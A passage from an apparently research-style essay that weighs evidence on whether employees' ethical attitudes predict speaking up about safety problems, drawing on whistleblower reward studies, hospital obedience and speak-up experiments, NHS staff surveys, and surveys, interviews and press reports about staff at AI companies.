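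The court rulings are some evidence against a large effect of this kind. Lawsuits increased, so if the larger rewards put some people off, they attracted more. But rewards were already available in every court in the study before the rulings, so people who dislike the idea of payment may have been staying away already, whatever the amount. The healthcare comparison is closer to a test of payment against no payment. It also suggests that rewards increase reporting, but hospitals and other companies differ in too many other ways to be sure.

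*Whistle-Blowers’ Experiences in Fraud Litigation against Pharmaceutical Companies* (Kesselheim, Studdert and Mello, 2010) reports interviews with 26 of the 42 whistleblowers it identified in 17 successful False Claims Act cases against drug manufacturers. All 26 said the financial reward had not motivated them to join the lawsuit. Eleven spoke of integrity, seven of public safety or altruism, seven of justice, and five of protecting themselves from blame. Some gave more than one motive.

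All 26 whistleblowers received money, with a median of $3 million, so they had good reason to play down its importance. Kesselheim and colleagues acknowledge this and the risk that people misremember their motives years later. But some details support the whistleblowers' account. Only six had set out to file this kind of lawsuit. Others had gone to a lawyer about something else, such as unfair treatment at work, or had sued after encouragement from family or friends. Eighteen of the 22 who worked for the accused company had first tried to fix the problem internally, which someone seeking a reward would have little reason to do.

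These interviews are compatible with the effect that Dey and colleagues found. If a ruling increases lawsuits by 6.9%, it causes only about one in fifteen of the suits filed afterward. Among 26 whistleblowers, that would be fewer than two people. Rewards could also increase lawsuits without changing any whistleblower's motives, because a lawyer who expects a share of the recovery has a reason to represent an employee who is acting for moral reasons.

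The interviews also show that a moral motive can depend heavily on the case. One whistleblower, who feared that a drug might kill someone, doubted they would have been as brave about a diaper-rash cream, and added, "I don't think I've got that great of character." This person would get the same score on a general survey question about ethics in both cases.

Access to evidence also played a part. For 16 of the 22 insiders, the trigger was a new job or promotion that exposed them to unfamiliar practices. Their longer-serving colleagues may have known about those practices for years. At an AI company, the person most likely to question a missing test may be someone new to the team, whatever the survey shows about staff values.

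Very large rewards could reduce workers' access to evidence. The McCombs School of Business' *For Whistleblowing, Bigger Rewards Can Backfire* describes a theoretical model in which a manager discovers a defect and decides whether to tell a worker, who could fix it or report it outside the company. Managers in the model share the information when rewards are moderate but withhold it when rewards are too large, so fewer problems come out. The model is a reason for caution, but it isn't evidence that real managers behave this way.

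### What a count of reports measures

Most companies that want to know whether their staff speak up will count the reports they receive. *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Stubben and Welch, 2020) draws on nearly two million internal reports from more than 1,000 publicly traded US companies. More than half concerned personnel matters such as harassment and discrimination. About 8% concerned workplace safety, and fewer than 1% concerned accounting, even though US law required these systems specifically for accounting problems.

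A large number of reports could mean that a company has many problems, or that its employees trust the reporting system. Stubben and Welch found that companies with more reports later faced fewer material lawsuits and smaller government fines, which supports the second explanation. Their 2018 article on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, *Internal Whistleblowing’s Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements*, gives figures from an earlier version of the study. Companies whose use of the reporting system was one standard deviation higher had 6.9% fewer pending lawsuits over the next three years and paid 20.4% less in settlements.

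This doesn't prove that reports prevent lawsuits. Well-run companies may both encourage reporting and break fewer laws, and Stubben and Welch found that companies with weaker governance used their systems less. The data came from NAVEX Global, which sells reporting systems and benefits from the conclusion. Still, the results make it hard to treat a low number of reports as good news. The researchers write in an article on the vendor's site (NAVEX Global, 2018) that many executive teams had a "goal" of receiving no reports, which a company can easily achieve by not telling employees that the system exists.

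Soltes (2020), in *Paper Versus Practice*, tested the reporting hotlines of nearly 250 companies by making four inquiries about alleged misconduct. According to ProMarket, one-fifth of the companies had obstacles such as disconnected phone lines and bounced e-mails. An employee with strong principles could try to report misconduct at one of these companies and still not appear in its count of reports.

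The invented figures below show how three very different companies could each log 16 reports of skipped safety tests.

| | Company A | Company B | Company C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees who saw a skipped test | 20 | 40 | 80 |
| Share who try to report it | 80% | 40% | 80% |
| Share of attempts that get through | 100% | 100% | 25% |
| Reports logged | 16 | 16 | 16 |

Staff at Company B are half as willing to report as those at Company A. Staff at Company C are just as willing as those at Company A, but Company C skips far more tests and its reporting channel usually fails. Someone who saw only the bottom row might conclude that staff at all three companies were equally committed to safety.

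Counts from real reporting channels also leave out concerns that people raise in other ways. Among the whistleblowers Dey and colleagues studied who had first reported internally, most had gone to their supervisor or to top management, and at most 4% had used a hotline. But a few people can inflate a count. The SEC received about 27,000 tips in fiscal 2025, about 12,000 of them from two individuals.

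### When incentives make attitudes more or less useful

Even if money, job risk and access explain much of who reports, ethical commitment can still explain some of it. It explains little when incentives push nearly everyone in the same direction, but a moderate change in incentives can make it explain more. Kaiser and Wilson's model, in which the chance of acting depends on commitment minus difficulty, shows why. Suppose again that half of a company's engineers have a commitment of 0 and half have a commitment of 2, and that all of them have seen a danger they could report to a regulator. The difficulty values are invented.

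| Conditions | Difficulty | Chance of reporting, commitment 0 | Chance of reporting, commitment 2 | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection or reward | 6 | 0.2% | 1.8% | 0.08 |
| Protection and a reward | 1 | 27% | 73% | 0.46 |
| Penalties for staying silent | −3 | 95% | 99% | 0.13 |

A survey of commitment is little help in predicting who will report under the first set of conditions, where almost nobody does, or under the last, where almost everyone does. With protection and a reward, the survey would be useful, even though the reward has greatly increased reporting. Evidence that rewards work therefore doesn't show that ethics is irrelevant.

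If the low-cost hypothesis is right and commitment matters less when people have more to lose by reporting, the correlation in the top row would be even lower. Researchers can't test this with the fraud studies. They would need to survey employees before a ruling like the three that Dey and colleagues studied, then record which witnesses reported before and after it.

Under this model, a survey at an AI company may fail to predict who reports because of the conditions for reporting rather than the staff. If the company repaired a broken hotline and protected the people who used it, the same survey might then predict who would speak up.

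## Healthcare: rank, doubt and speaking up about danger to patients

The fraud studies don't record how much the employees cared about ethics. In healthcare, nearly everyone states an ethical commitment, because nurses and doctors learn during training to put patients' safety first. They also have frequent chances to act on it. In the 2025 staff survey by England's public health service, the NHS (2026), 34% of staff said they had seen an error, near miss or incident in the previous month that could have hurt patients or staff. At that rate, a hospital with 1,400 staff would have enough witnesses in a month to test whether values predict reporting, whereas a study of federal employees would have to follow about 4,600 people for a year.

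Healthcare also has a steep hierarchy. Doctors give nurses orders, and senior doctors can make or break a trainee's career.

### An overdose ordered by telephone

In 1966 Charles Hofling and colleagues published an experiment on 22 nurses who did not know they were taking part. Simply Psychology's *Hofling Hospital Experiment (1966)* describes the procedure. A researcher calling himself Dr. Smith, whom none of the nurses had met, telephoned each of them on night duty. He asked the nurse to give a patient 20 milligrams of a drug called Astroten, whose label gave a maximum daily dose of 10 milligrams. He said he was in a desperate hurry and would sign the authorization when he arrived in about ten minutes. The drug was a harmless placebo, and a hidden observer stopped each nurse before the patient received any.

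The nurses had good grounds to refuse. They couldn't confirm who was calling, hospital rules banned medication orders by telephone, the drug was not on the ward's stock list, and the dose was twice the maximum. Yet 21 of the 22 went to give it. When the researchers described the situation to 21 student nurses and 12 graduate nurses at another hospital, all the students and ten of the graduates said they would refuse.

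As in the student experiments on defiance, the researchers asked one group for predictions and observed another. Most of the people who made predictions were also less experienced than the nurses on the wards. The experiment therefore can't show whether nurses who cared more about patients were less likely to comply. Only one nurse refused, so there was also almost no difference in behavior to predict.

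In interviews soon afterward, about half of the 21 said they had not noticed that the dose was too high. If so, their concern for patients gave them no reason to object to it. Without them, 11 or 12 nurses remain, and only one of these refused, so roughly nine in ten still complied. More may have noticed, since a nurse who had knowingly fetched an overdose had an obvious reason to deny it.

Distraction probably explains part of the gap between what nurses predicted and what they did, because a nurse on a ward has other patients to look after and an impatient doctor on the phone.

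The nurses who had noticed the dose assumed that a doctor's order must be safe. They said that doctors often gave orders by telephone and became annoyed when nurses refused. When people routinely break a rule, another breach no longer looks like a warning sign. If teams at the engineer's company often file test results late, she has less reason to be alarmed by a missing result, however much she cares about safety.

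### A familiar drug and someone to ask

In 1977 Steven Rank and Cardell Jacobson published a similar experiment with 18 nurses. They changed three things, and the result reversed.

| | Hofling and colleagues | Rank and Jacobson |
|---|---|---|
| Caller | A doctor the nurses didn't know | Someone using the name of a doctor they knew |
| Drug | Unfamiliar | Valium |
| Colleagues | Nobody available to ask | Nurses could consult freely |
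| Prepared to give the overdose | 21 of 22 (95%) | 2 of 18 (11%) |

The difference is too large to be due to chance. Nurses' concern for patients is unlikely to have grown enough in 11 years to account for it, though their deference to doctors may have declined. The 11% figure is imprecise because, with a sample of only 18, the true rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 35%.

Knowing the drug probably helped. A nurse who has often given Valium can recognize an overdose without reading the label and knows what it could do to the patient, so the nurse is less likely to assume that the doctor knows better. Being able to consult colleagues may also have helped, since they can confirm that the dose is wrong and share the blame for refusing. The effect of recognizing the doctor's name is harder to guess, because nurses may find it easier to question a doctor they know, or they may trust that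 doctor more.

Since all three conditions changed together, the experiment can't show which of them mattered. Separating their effects would take eight groups of nurses, one for each combination. Still, the two experiments show that people with the same professional ethic can behave in almost opposite ways when conditions change.

The engineer's situation partly resembles both. She understands what the missing test is for, as the nurses understood Valium, but she doesn't know whether another team ran it. If she can check that team's records or ask someone on it, she may resolve her doubt in a few minutes. Otherwise, she may decide that her manager must have had a good reason to sign.

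His signature could also make her feel less responsible, as Dr. Smith's promise to sign may have done for the nurses. In *When Nurses Obey or Defy Inappropriate Physician Orders*, Krackow and Blass (1995) sent questionnaires to 500 nurses that asked them to recall an order they had thought could harm a patient. According to the science video publisher JoVE, nurses who had obeyed and nurses who had refused differed in their sense of responsibility. But the nurses were describing past events, and someone who has carried out a harmful order has a strong reason to hold the doctor responsible.

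### When a senior colleague makes a mistake

More recent studies use simulated emergencies in which an actor or a colleague makes planned mistakes. Simply Psychology describes a 2020 study by Delaloye and colleagues in which someone playing a senior physician gave 48 pediatric resuscitation teams an incorrect order for a heart-rhythm drug. Half of the teams followed it. Teams were more likely to do so when their members were poor at challenging one another and when the physician behaved more hierarchically. The presence of colleagues alone therefore doesn't prevent obedience, because someone has to voice a doubt before the others can support it.

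In *A behavioural study of obedience in health professional students* (2022), 59 students training as paramedics or respiratory therapists watched an actor playing a senior anesthesiologist repeatedly fail to insert a breathing tube into a mannequin. Thirty-eight (64%) directly challenged him. The rate may be lower in a real emergency. The actors were told to be authoritative but tended to be dismissive, and the staff running the simulation wondered whether this had made it easier to object.

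Counting only direct challenges can also make people seem to speak up less than they do. *The patient is awake and we need to stay calm* describes a simulation in which obstetricians deliberately made errors of judgment or behaved unprofessionally in front of residents, midwives and nurses. The lower-ranking staff mostly challenged the obstetricians indirectly. For example, a midwife might ask whether to call another doctor rather than say the decision is wrong.

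A colleague's indirect challenge to a doctor can protect the patient if the doctor understands it. Otherwise, the two may later disagree about whether the colleague spoke up. Similarly, an AI engineer might ask her manager, "Has the other team sent its results yet?" and think she has raised her concern, while he hears only a question about scheduling. If a survey asked them both whether she had reported the problem, they could honestly give contradictory answers.

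Hierarchy can also change which way of raising a concern seems easiest. *Effectiveness of an Immersive Virtual Reality Simulation Speak-Up Training Program* cites a review in which hierarchical workplaces led East Asian nurses to prefer formal reporting systems to direct conversation. They may find it easier to file a report than to ask an awkward question in front of a superior. An AI company that judged its staff's willingness to speak up by what they said in meetings could therefore underestimate those who prefer to file a report.

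### Training people to speak up

If clinicians stay silent because they don't know how to object, training should help. Raemer, Kolbe and colleagues (2015), in *Improving anesthesiologists' ability to speak up in the operating room*, tested this on 71 fully qualified anesthesiologists in Boston. They ran a 50-minute workshop on speaking up, which 35 were randomly assigned to attend before a simulated operation and 36 after it. The workshop covered reasons to speak up, conversational techniques and a step-by-step guide, and included role-play. According to the trial's registration, Mass General Brigham's *Improving Faculty's Ability to Speak Up to Others in the Operating Room*, the comparison group first had unrelated training in resuscitation.

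During the operation, a surgeon fell asleep, a nurse turned on a speakerphone at a bad moment, and another anesthesiologist ordered the wrong treatment for air in a patient's bloodstream. Raemer and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the groups' responses to any of these events.

The trial was too small to rule out a useful effect. With about 35 people in each group, it was likely to detect a difference only if the workshop raised the share who spoke up by around 30 percentage points, and a smaller improvement could still matter in a hospital. But the result is a reason not to assume that a short course will change what people do.

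Other training has had better results. *A systematic review exploring the content and outcomes of interventions* describes a similar study by Pian-Smith and colleagues, in which anesthesiologists spoke up more after a workshop. The researchers had told participants they would have chances to practice speaking up, and had expected them to score much higher than they did. An earlier review, *Speaking up for patient safety by hospital-based health care professionals*, found two studies in which interns and residents behaved differently after training. In three others, more participants said they felt able to speak up, but this doesn't show that they changed their behavior.

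In both anesthesiology studies, participants were less likely to speak up to the circulating nurse, who fetches supplies and coordinates the room. Fear of a superior can't easily explain this. The review suggests the anesthesiologists did not appreciate the nurse's role. In Raemer's simulation, they may also have thought a speakerphone was less dangerous than a sleeping surgeon.

After the simulation, the anesthesiologists often said they had stayed silent because they were uncertain about the problem, respected the other person's experience or expected repercussions. Getting a second opinion was one of the things that helped them speak up, which fits Rank and Jacobson's result. Familiarity with the other person was mentioned both as a help and as a reason for silence. The engineer's friendship with her manager might likewise make it easier to ask him about the test but harder to take her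 concern to someone above him.

### Fear and futility

Some people may stay silent because they fear that reporting will hurt them. Others may feel safe but think that nobody would act on a report. The NHS survey has questions about both, first for unsafe clinical practice and then for any concern.

| Type of concern | Would feel safe or secure raising it | Confident the organization would address it |
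|---|---|---|
| Unsafe clinical practice | 71.1% | 55.5% |
| Anything that concerns them | 60.3% | 47.6% |

These results cover about 751,000 staff at 206 NHS organizations, with a response rate of 49%. All four figures were the lowest in five years. Since 2021, the share who would feel secure raising concerns about unsafe practice had fallen by 4.1 percentage points, and the share confident of a response by 4.0.

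At least 15.6% of staff feel secure about reporting unsafe practice but are not confident that their organization would address it. The share could be higher, because some staff who are confident of a response may not feel secure. Stronger protection against retaliation would do little for people who already feel secure. They would need evidence that reports lead to changes.

The survey shows a similar gap between official encouragement and what staff expect to happen. While 86% said their organization encourages them to report errors and near misses, 67% said it acts to prevent a repeat, and 59% said it treats the people involved fairly. The charity Patient Safety Learning calls this a significant disconnect between what organizations tell staff and how staff expect to be treated. However, some of those who didn't say their organization treats people fairly may have been unsure rather than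 expecting unfair treatment.

The General Medical Council (GMC), which regulates doctors in the UK, recently surveyed more than 10,000 doctors who were neither consultants nor in formal training posts. Doctors' Association UK's *Speaking out should not put doctors' careers at risk* (2026) reports that, of those who had not reported bullying, harassment or discrimination, 67% thought reporting would make no difference. That is more than the 54% to 60%, depending on the type of post, who feared consequences such as damage to their careers. The two figures add up to at least 121%, so at least a fifth must have had both reasons.

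This survey was about how staff are treated, so doctors might weigh the risks differently if a patient were in danger. People may also find it easier to say that reporting was pointless than to admit they were afraid. But their pessimism may be justified, as Pandolfo, Reader and Gillespie (2025) note in *Safety listening in organizations* that safety incidents often involve a failure to listen to people who had raised concerns.

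Many doctors also fear the consequences of speaking up. The Independent reports that in a 2024 British Medical Association survey of 1,578 doctors, 61% said they might not raise concerns because they were afraid that they or colleagues could be unfairly blamed or suffer in other ways. In the same survey, 26% would not feel confident raising concerns about patient care, up from 10% of about 7,900 doctors in 2018. The increase may partly reflect differences in who answered, especially as the later survey was much smaller.

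Doctors seem less hesitant to speak up when their superiors expect it. In the GMC's *The national training survey 2026* (2026), 79% of trainees said they never felt apprehensive or hesitant about escalating a patient to the supervising clinician. A trainee who does this is usually asking a senior doctor for help, not accusing one of a mistake. If the engineer's company required staff to tell the head of safety about every missing result, she could present her report as routine rather than as a complaint about her manager.

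Fear and futility are easy to confuse in research. Oelrich's measure of fear in the study of China, Germany and Russia included the worry that nobody would investigate properly, so part of its link with silence may have been due to a sense of futility. An AI company could measure the two separately by asking staff, "If you reported a skipped test, what would happen to you?" and "What would happen to the release?" An anonymous hotline might help staff who worry about the first question, but it could do little about the second unless the company can tell anonymous reporters what it did in response.

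Answers to such questions don't show how many people report. Between 2021 and 2025, NHS staff became less likely to say they would feel secure raising concerns about unsafe practice. Over the same period, among staff who had experienced harassment, bullying or abuse, the share who said that they or a colleague had reported it rose from 49% to 55%. For physical violence, the share rose from 71% to 75%. Those incidents harmed staff rather than patients, so the figures don't prove that fear has no effect. But someone predicting these rates from how secure staff felt would have expected them to fall.

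### Individual attitudes, leadership and climate

In *See something, say something*, Tedone, Mesmer-Magnus and colleagues combined 49 studies, with 50,856 participants, on safety voice, which means speaking up about workplace safety to prevent harm. They found that people spoke up more where the work environment, the organization's leaders and workers at all levels supported safety. People who spoke up more also tended to follow safety rules more, even after accounting for their safety knowledge and motivation.

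Individual attitudes are still relevant. Tedone and colleagues found that workers who support safety matter, along with leaders and the wider environment. In *Workplace Safety*, Christian, Bradley-Geist and Wallace (2009) found that individual knowledge and motivation were most strongly related to safe behavior in general, closely followed by safety climate (employees' shared sense of how much their organization values safety). But safe behavior includes routine acts such as following procedures. Motivation may be a better guide to whether someone wears protective equipment than to whether they contradict a superior.

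Attitudes and climate also help predict different things. If everyone on a ward has the same cautious manager, the climate can help explain why that ward reports less than another, but not why one nurse there speaks up and another doesn't. In the NHS survey, 70% of staff at community health organizations felt safe to speak up about anything, compared with 54% at ambulance services. The difference may reflect management, the nature of the work or both. The NHS could use it to decide where to look for unreported problems, but not to predict which paramedic will report one.

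Much of this research relies on self-reports. *Speaking up to prevent harm*, by Noort, Reader and Gillespie, reviews research on safety voice in healthcare, aviation, construction and other settings. According to Simply Psychology, its 48 studies were mostly self-reports. As in the whistleblowing surveys, self-reporting can inflate the link, and people may judge the climate by how their managers responded when they spoke up.

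*Speaking Up About Patient Safety, Withholding Voice and Safety Climate*, a survey of healthcare trainees in Colombia, Mexico and Spain, has the same weaknesses. Trainees who described their environment as more encouraging were more likely to say they had spoken up. Of the 771 with clinical experience, 88% had been concerned about a patient's safety in the previous month, 69% had prevented a colleague from making an error, and more than a third had stayed silent in a risky situation. The last two figures add up to more than 100%, so some trainees must have prevented an error in one situation and stayed silent in another.

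Co-workers and leaders may account for some of those changes. In Safety+Health's *On Research*, a researcher who studies co-worker support says that, in several studies, more than half of employees did not speak up when they saw something unsafe. *Maybe I'm not that approachable*, based on simulations with obstetricians, argues that researchers have concentrated on making subordinates braver and neglected how team leaders keep them quiet. In Delaloye's experiment, teams were more likely to follow the wrong order when the physician was more hierarchical, which supports that criticism with observed behavior. But the researchers did not randomly assign the physician's manner, so the result can't show that it caused the teams to obey.

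## What AI staff say about safety and about their own silence

England's health service publishes what hundreds of thousands of its staff expect to happen if they raise a concern. The evidence on AI companies is much thinner. It consists mainly of surveys of AI researchers (many of whom work at universities), a public relations agency's survey of "AI workers," an advocacy group's interviews, and remarks unnamed employees made to journalists. None of it links what someone said about safety to what the same person later did.

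### Surveys of AI researchers

Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues surveyed AI researchers in September and October 2019 for *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021). They asked each respondent about two of three military uses of AI, chosen at random: lethal autonomous weapons, surveillance for intelligence agencies, and logistics. They then asked those who opposed other researchers' work on one of these what they would do if their own organization took it up.

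Among respondents who opposed work on lethal autonomous weapons, 75% said they would avoid the project themselves, 42% said they would resign or threaten to, and fewer than 1% said they would do nothing. Among all respondents, 31% said they would resign or threaten to, and 25% said they would speak out in the media or online.

These are forecasts about an imagined event, and the experiments on defiance suggest they are too high. The option "resign or threaten to resign" also combines two acts with very different consequences, since someone can threaten to leave and then stay. Respondents were more likely than non-respondents to work in academia, so many may have been imagining a decision their employer was unlikely to make.

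Outsiders can't check the forecasts against what respondents did, because Zhang and colleagues withheld individual answers. The field is small enough that the details could identify people. Anyone who tried to link AI staff's survey answers to their later conduct would have a harder time protecting identities, since a single company's safety team is far smaller than the field.

The rest of the published questions were about policy. For example, 68% of respondents said AI safety should get more priority than it did, up from 47% in a 2016 survey that defined safety more narrowly. Also, 59% agreed that research institutions should review the ethical implications of work before publishing it. Respondents who gave safety a higher priority were more likely to support these reviews, but this shows only that one attitude predicts another.

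Two newer surveys cover beliefs about risk. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a mid-2024 survey of people who had recently posted AI papers online. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) describes a survey of a much smaller group about catastrophic risk.

| Survey | Source of respondents | Number who answered | Main subject |
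|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Authors at two leading machine learning conferences | 524 of 3,030 (17%) | Governance, with some questions on respondents' own likely conduct |
| O'Donovan and colleagues | Authors of AI papers posted online | 4,260 of 99,516 (4%) | Benefits, harms and worries |
| Field | Mostly conference authors, plus PhD students, personal contacts and research fellows | 111 of 1,090 (10%) | Beliefs about catastrophic risk |

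Who responded matters more than the low response rates. In O'Donovan and colleagues' sample, 77% worked at universities or research organizations, and in Field's sample only about 16% worked in industry. Both samples therefore offer few answers relevant to how staff at a leading AI company think.

O'Donovan and colleagues asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The most common answers were malicious use (11%), misuse (10%) and misinformation (9%), while 3% of researchers named existential risk, meaning a threat to humanity's survival. More than 3% may have been worried about existential risk, since the question allowed only one answer. The answers are also more than two years old, and AI has become far more capable since then. A researcher's biggest worry is also a poor predictor of what they would report. An engineer who worries most about misinformation may still be alarmed to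 find that nobody has tested whether a model helps people make biological weapons.

In Field's survey, 77% of respondents agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. These figures add up to 120%, so at least a fifth of respondents must have agreed with both statements. Respondents from industry leaned toward agreeing with both, on average. A company where nearly all staff say that researchers should take catastrophic risks seriously could therefore still employ many people who would regard the engineer's missing test as a formality.

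Other recent surveys that O'Donovan and colleagues describe also have little to do with conduct. One collected forecasts from 2,778 researchers, including their estimates of the probability that AI would cause human extinction. Others covered researchers' views on the prospects of current methods, the balance of risks and benefits, or regulation. Someone who predicts a 10% chance of extinction has not committed to doing anything about it, and might report every skipped test, leave the field, or decide that one more test would make no difference.

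### A survey about silence

Movchan Agency, a public relations firm, surveyed AI workers about a situation closer to the engineer's. *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that 82% of respondents said they had stayed quiet in an internal meeting about a safety, capability or accuracy concern because speaking up felt professionally risky. 54% said this had happened more than once. Asked why they had stayed silent, 42% cited fear of being blacklisted in the industry and 40% cited fear of losing equity. In addition, 72% said they would personally support a memorandum to pause AI capabilities.

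There are reasons to be wary of these figures. Three months before Mousicos's article, *A PR Firm Is Using Fake Publicists With AI-Generated Headshots* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reported that Movchan had used invented publicists to pitch stories to journalists. Clients who replied to Harrison Dupré said they hadn't known. This is a good reason not to take the agency's word for who answered the survey, though it doesn't prove that anything is wrong with the results. Before relying on the 82%, a reader would need to know how many people took part, how Movchan found them and how it checked that they worked in AI. The term "AI workers" could cover anyone from a safety researcher at a leading lab to a salesperson at a chatbot startup.

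Even with a perfect sample, 82% would not be the rate at which AI workers stay silent about safety problems. The question covered capability and accuracy as well as safety, so a yes could come from someone who let a slightly flattering chart go unchallenged or from someone who kept quiet about a skipped weapons test. It also included a reason for the silence, so people who kept quiet because they were unsure of the facts or thought nobody would listen might have answered no.

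The figure also depends on how many concerns people have had. Suppose that, of every 100 respondents, 54 had stayed silent exactly twice and another 28 once, for a total of 136 silences. If each of the 100 had had two concerns, they would have kept quiet about 68% of them, but if each had had 20, only about 7%. Movchan's headline figure could therefore come from a workforce that usually stays silent or from one that nearly always speaks up. The survey of healthcare trainees in Colombia, Mexico and Spain avoided some of this uncertainty by asking about a single month.

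The reasons people gave are plausible, given what whistleblowers in other industries have lost. AI staff often hold shares that they forfeit if they leave too early, and a specialist may have only a few possible employers. But at least 18% of those asked must have given neither blacklisting nor equity as a reason. Some of them may have kept quiet because they had doubts, thought speaking up would be futile, or felt loyal, all of which discouraged reporting in other fields.

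The published totals, with 72% supporting a pause and 82% having stayed silent at some point, do not establish whether supporters are less likely to speak up at work, or whether fear keeps them quiet. If both percentages describe the same respondents, at least 54% of them supported a pause and had stayed silent. But this overlap would exist even if supporters were more outspoken than everyone else. The totals are consistent with 75% of supporters and all of the others having stayed silent, and also with all of the supporters and only 36% of the others having done so. To find out whether supporting a pause predicts speaking up, Movchan would have to report how often each group stayed silent.

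Even that comparison could mislead, because staff who care a lot about safety probably notice more problems. They could stay silent more often than their colleagues and still raise more concerns.

### The AI Whistleblower Initiative

The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit, has designed a survey for employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. It developed the questions with Coventry University, whose ethics board approved them. The questions cover what concerns staff could raise, what stops them from speaking up, how companies evaluate concerns, and which channels staff can use. AIWI has promised a report but appears not to have published any results as of early December 2026.

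Because the survey has to be anonymous, AIWI can't ask respondents for proof of employment. It recruits through channels that give it some idea of who is answering, and it asks trivial questions that only someone inside these companies should be able to answer. It also looks for contradictory answers and odd patterns in how people move through the survey. These checks should catch most outsiders, though a recent former employee might pass them.

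People who choose to answer a whistleblowing group's survey may be unusually worried about safety or unusually unhappy with their employer, and the most frightened staff may not answer. AIWI advises people to use a personal device on a private network and lets them skip any question, including the one about where they work. It also promises not to collect metadata, but says elsewhere on the same page that it monitors metadata on survey completion. This inconsistency might deter cautious employees from taking the survey.

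Companies can make staff harder to reach. According to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, one AI company sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter over a campaign that asked employees whether they supported internal whistleblowing channels.

When AIWI's results arrive, they should be a better guide than Movchan's to why staff at the leading labs stay silent. But AIWI doesn't plan to compare companies, and because the answers are anonymous, nobody can check them against what respondents later do.

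AIWI has also interviewed current and former employees of these companies. According to its 2025 post *Call on AI Companies*, many of them don't know, understand or trust their company's internal reporting system. One said they weren't well informed about the procedures and that "it feels uncomfortable to inquire about them directly." Another expected that using official channels would lead to "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination."

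Looking up a reporting procedure should be one of the easiest things to do, yet asking about it can be uncomfortable. An engineer who has to ask the legal department how to report a concern signals that she might have one, whereas she could read a published policy at home without anyone knowing. Knowing the procedure could affect whether people report, since federal employees who knew more about what oversight bodies do were more likely to have reported wrongdoing.

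Subtle consequences are also harder to challenge in court than a dismissal, because an employee would struggle to prove that her report was the reason her manager stopped inviting her to meetings.

AIWI quotes only two insiders in its post and doesn't say how many it interviewed, so "many" could mean a handful. It was also campaigning for companies to publish their whistleblowing policies, so it had a reason to choose quotes that supported the campaign. In mid-2025, five of the six companies AIWI examined had not published theirs. Transformer reports that some have since done so, and The Information describes a step by OpenAI that followed similar ones by Anthropic. Publishing a policy helps staff who don't know the procedure more easily than staff who don't trust it.

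### What unnamed employees tell journalists

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, November 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies. The sources said many employees no longer believed the most powerful internal models could be released safely. Some insiders thought researchers could fix the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Researchers and employees also told Mills they feared executives would put profits before safety.

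Employees who talk to a reporter are taking an action as well as expressing a view. Those who do it without permission risk losing their jobs if the company finds out, so they have shown more willingness to take a personal risk than someone who answers a survey. Some may count as whistleblowers, if they disclosed a practice they considered illegitimate.

But we can't use the number of sources to estimate the share of employees who hold these views, because the sources included people outside the companies and Mills doesn't say how many were employees. People with worries also have more reason to talk to a journalist than people without them. The claim that "many" employees hold these views comes from what the sources had seen and heard of their colleagues, who may have sounded more or less worried than they were. Because the sources are unnamed, nobody can find out whether they had raised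 the same fears with their managers first.

A few people do speak under their own names. Mills notes that Anthropic's alignment lead, who works on making models behave as intended, wrote publicly in September that development was quickly becoming too fast to keep safe, in a statement that quoted an essay by the company's chief executive. Agreeing with the boss in public is much less risky than accusing the boss of putting profits first, so it is weaker evidence of what someone would do if they disagreed with the boss. Anthropic told Mills that it might slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage, and OpenAI said that its new safety requirements could slow releases. If staff believe these assurances, they may find it easier to raise concerns internally.

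Contracts also affect who speaks publicly. *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026) summarizes a Washington Post report on Google DeepMind's London office, where many employees were hired on the condition that they sign a non-disparagement agreement, a promise not to criticize the company. Two employees told the Post that colleagues had organized a discussion of the agreement. Dozens took part, and some openly compared the agreement to George Orwell's *1984*.

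It is unclear whether Google would enforce the agreement or whether a court would let it. One employee thought it was meant to intimidate people whether or not it was enforceable. The case shows how much apparent willingness to speak can depend on the audience. Some employees criticized the agreement in front of dozens of colleagues, but those who described the discussion to a newspaper did so anonymously. Someone who judged DeepMind staff only by their public statements would miss the internal criticism. It is easy to make the same mistake about people who have left a company. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* makes this point about former staff whose exit agreements barred them from revealing that they had signed.

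### Staff who worry and keep working

Some AI researchers fear the technology they are building. Introducing an interview with the journalist Jasmine Sun, who has talked to many of them off the record, Qureshi writes that many expect AI to displace workers on a massive scale and some think there is a chance it will kill everyone. Researchers also told Huo in September 2026 that the leading companies were too focused on racing one another (*Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried*).

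An obvious explanation is that their fears are sincere but weaker than the attraction of the money and the work. Another is that they think staying is the better way to act on those fears. In an online discussion titled *safety researchers should take public stance*, someone who works on AI capabilities at Anthropic wrote that they would probably favor a controlled slowdown to between a fifth and a tenth of the current pace. They saw speeding up AI as a downside of their work, but thought the work was probably good overall because it gave Anthropic more influence. They said they would probably quit if many people at other labs felt the same way and they could count on some cooperation, but they saw no sign of this.

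This explanation is convenient for anyone who wants to keep a well-paid job, and an outsider can't tell how much that convenience influenced it. But it makes resignation a poor test of this person's commitment, because they believe that resigning on their own would do more harm than good. They also said they regularly express these views inside the company. If so, they are already raising concerns that a count of resignations or public statements would miss.

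## What AI staff have done, and what it cost them

When an employee at an AI company persuades a manager to delay a release, outsiders rarely hear about it. The public record therefore consists mostly of open letters, resignations and dismissals. The table lists the main cases since 2024, ordered roughly by how much the staff involved lost, from least to most.

| What happened | People known | Likely cost to them |
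|---|---|---|
| Signed the July 2026 letter on slowing AI | Nearly 1,400 | Very little, since OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed it |
| Signed the February 2026 letter on military AI | More than 200 in an early count, some anonymously | Perhaps some friction with management |
| Signed the 2024 "Right to Warn" letter | 13, six of them anonymously | Trouble with a current or future employer |
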